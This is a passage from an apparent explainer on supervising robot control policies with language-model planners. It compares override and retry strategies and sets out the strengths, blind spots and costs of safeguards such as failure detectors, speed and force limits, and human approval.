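| | Competent policy | Failing policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right proposals | 95 | 20 |
| Wrong proposals replaced | 4 of 5 | 64 of 80 |
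| Right proposals replaced | 19 of 95 | 4 of 20 |
| Right actions after supervision | 89.8 | 56.8 |

The competent policy makes few mistakes, so a supervisor has more chances to spoil a good action than to fix a bad one. It should override only when its own action is more likely to work than the policy's, which requires calibrated estimates of both probabilities. Mythos Preview's results suggest that it overestimated its own chances of success relative to MolmoAct's on familiar tasks. The size of its advantage on the new tasks is uncertain because there were only 36 attempts.

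### Retrying a skill

*Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently. Its planner, a coding agent such as Claude Code, chooses from a fixed list of commands and can't edit the VLA's movements. Most commands run ordinary control code to move the arm, turn the wrist or open the gripper. One briefly hands control to an unmodified VLA to grasp an object or turn a tap. The planner then checks the result and can reposition the arm and try again. In one attempt, it detected while moving the arm towards a basket that the VLA had never picked up a box of cream cheese, so it went back and repeated the grasp.

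| Benchmark | VLA alone | With the planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO, familiar tasks | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| LIBERO-Pro, changed instructions or positions | 50.0% | 82.4% |
| RoboCasa365, kitchen tasks | 30.0% | 57.2% |
| RoboTwin, two-armed tasks in altered scenes | 50.4% | 58.4% |

The system kept the VLA's skill on familiar tasks and did much better where the VLA was weak. This is probably largely because the planner did not interfere with the VLA during contact, although Zhang and colleagues also used different models from Berman and colleagues.

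The planner's success also depended on practice. For the LIBERO-Pro result, it first explored one version of each task, with permission to reset the scene, and saved what worked. When Zhang and colleagues removed these memories on one group of tasks, success with changed instructions fell only from 87% to 79%, compared with 45% for the VLA alone. With swapped positions, it fell from 87% to 31%, below the VLA's 42%. So without practice, the planner could still correct a misunderstood instruction but handled a new layout worse than the VLA did.

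Retrying works as long as the task is still possible after a failure. A planner can try again to pick up a box of cream cheese, but not a wine glass that the VLA has dropped and broken.

### Checks, limits and approval

Other safeguards catch different mistakes, and each has a cost.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check before each motion | A step into a visible obstacle, or stopping too early | Mistakes that the checker shares with the planner | Another model call or a delay |
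| Failure detector | An attempt that is starting to go wrong | Sudden accidents and unfamiliar kinds of failure | Records of past attempts, and false alarms |
| Limits on speed and force | Hard impacts | Harm that needs little force | Slower work, and some tasks become impossible |
| Limits on reachable objects | Contact with forbidden objects | Objects that the system misidentifies | Fewer tasks |
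| Human approval | Misunderstood goals and obvious dangers | Mistakes that look sensible in the request | Time and attention |

In *HumanCLAW*, Siyao and colleagues wrote a short list of questions to check before each skill is used, such as whether a stair is visible before the body climbs. The check can replace a proposed move with a safer one, but the bodies still often hit furniture. The model that proposes the move also judges it, so it may misread the same image twice. VIA's previews of planned gripper positions have the same weakness.

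A failure detector has to raise the alarm in time. Huang and colleagues measured 65 milliseconds per estimate for their method and 713 milliseconds for one that averages over reworded instructions. At 20 commands a second, the slower method would let about 14 commands through before producing an estimate.

Another difficulty is that a rule for stopping a robot before it fails can also interrupt attempts that would succeed. Zollo and Zemel proposed stopping a robot when its confidence was unusually low for that stage of the task and its gripper was close to an object. For a robot putting a wine bottle on a rack, the rule would have stopped one attempt before the robot knocked the bottle over, but it would also have interrupted another that succeeded.

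Some failure detectors use conformal prediction to limit false alarms. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes one for two-armed robots that sets its threshold using only normal attempts. This caps the rate of false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any given share of failures. False alarms can still exceed the cap as hardware wears out or sensors drift, so developers may have to set the threshold again.

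Limits on speed and force work even when the model's picture of the world is wrong. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a 20 kg robot carries 10 joules at one metre per second and 2.5 at half that speed. A low speed limit would have made the robot dog's collision with the bin gentler, regardless of the model's confidence that the way was clear. But it would not stop a robot from gently placing a metal bowl in a microwave. A strict force limit would also prevent useful jobs, such as pushing a heavy chair.

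Berman and colleagues call for ways to grant physical access "with clear limits", so that a system can affect some objects but not others. This is harder than limiting speed, because the system has to recognise the objects or locate them. Software can keep the gripper of an arm bolted to a table inside a fixed area, because the joint angles give the gripper's position. But a drone that relies on a faulty map could leave its permitted area while its software still placed it inside.

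A person can catch a mistaken goal that no force limit would detect. But frequent requests for help take up people's time, and people may stop reading them carefully. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, a robot arm sorted food using only partial information about a person's preferences, and it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. The person also needs an independent view of the scene, since the model's reasoning about the bin would have sounded sensible to anyone who couldn't see the bin.

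Combining safeguards works best when they fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss 20% of dangerous actions independently, together they miss 4%. But if both depend on the same camera image, a reflection in a glass door can cause both to miss a danger, and the pair may still miss nearly 20%.

When a model controls a new body, developers can limit its speed and force and require human approval from the first attempt, because these safeguards don't depend on a record of past successes. Each supervised attempt then adds to the record needed for a calibrated threshold or a failure detector. With the costs used above, the robot would need about 150 successes in a row on one kind of task before a developer could reasonably let it do that task without asking.
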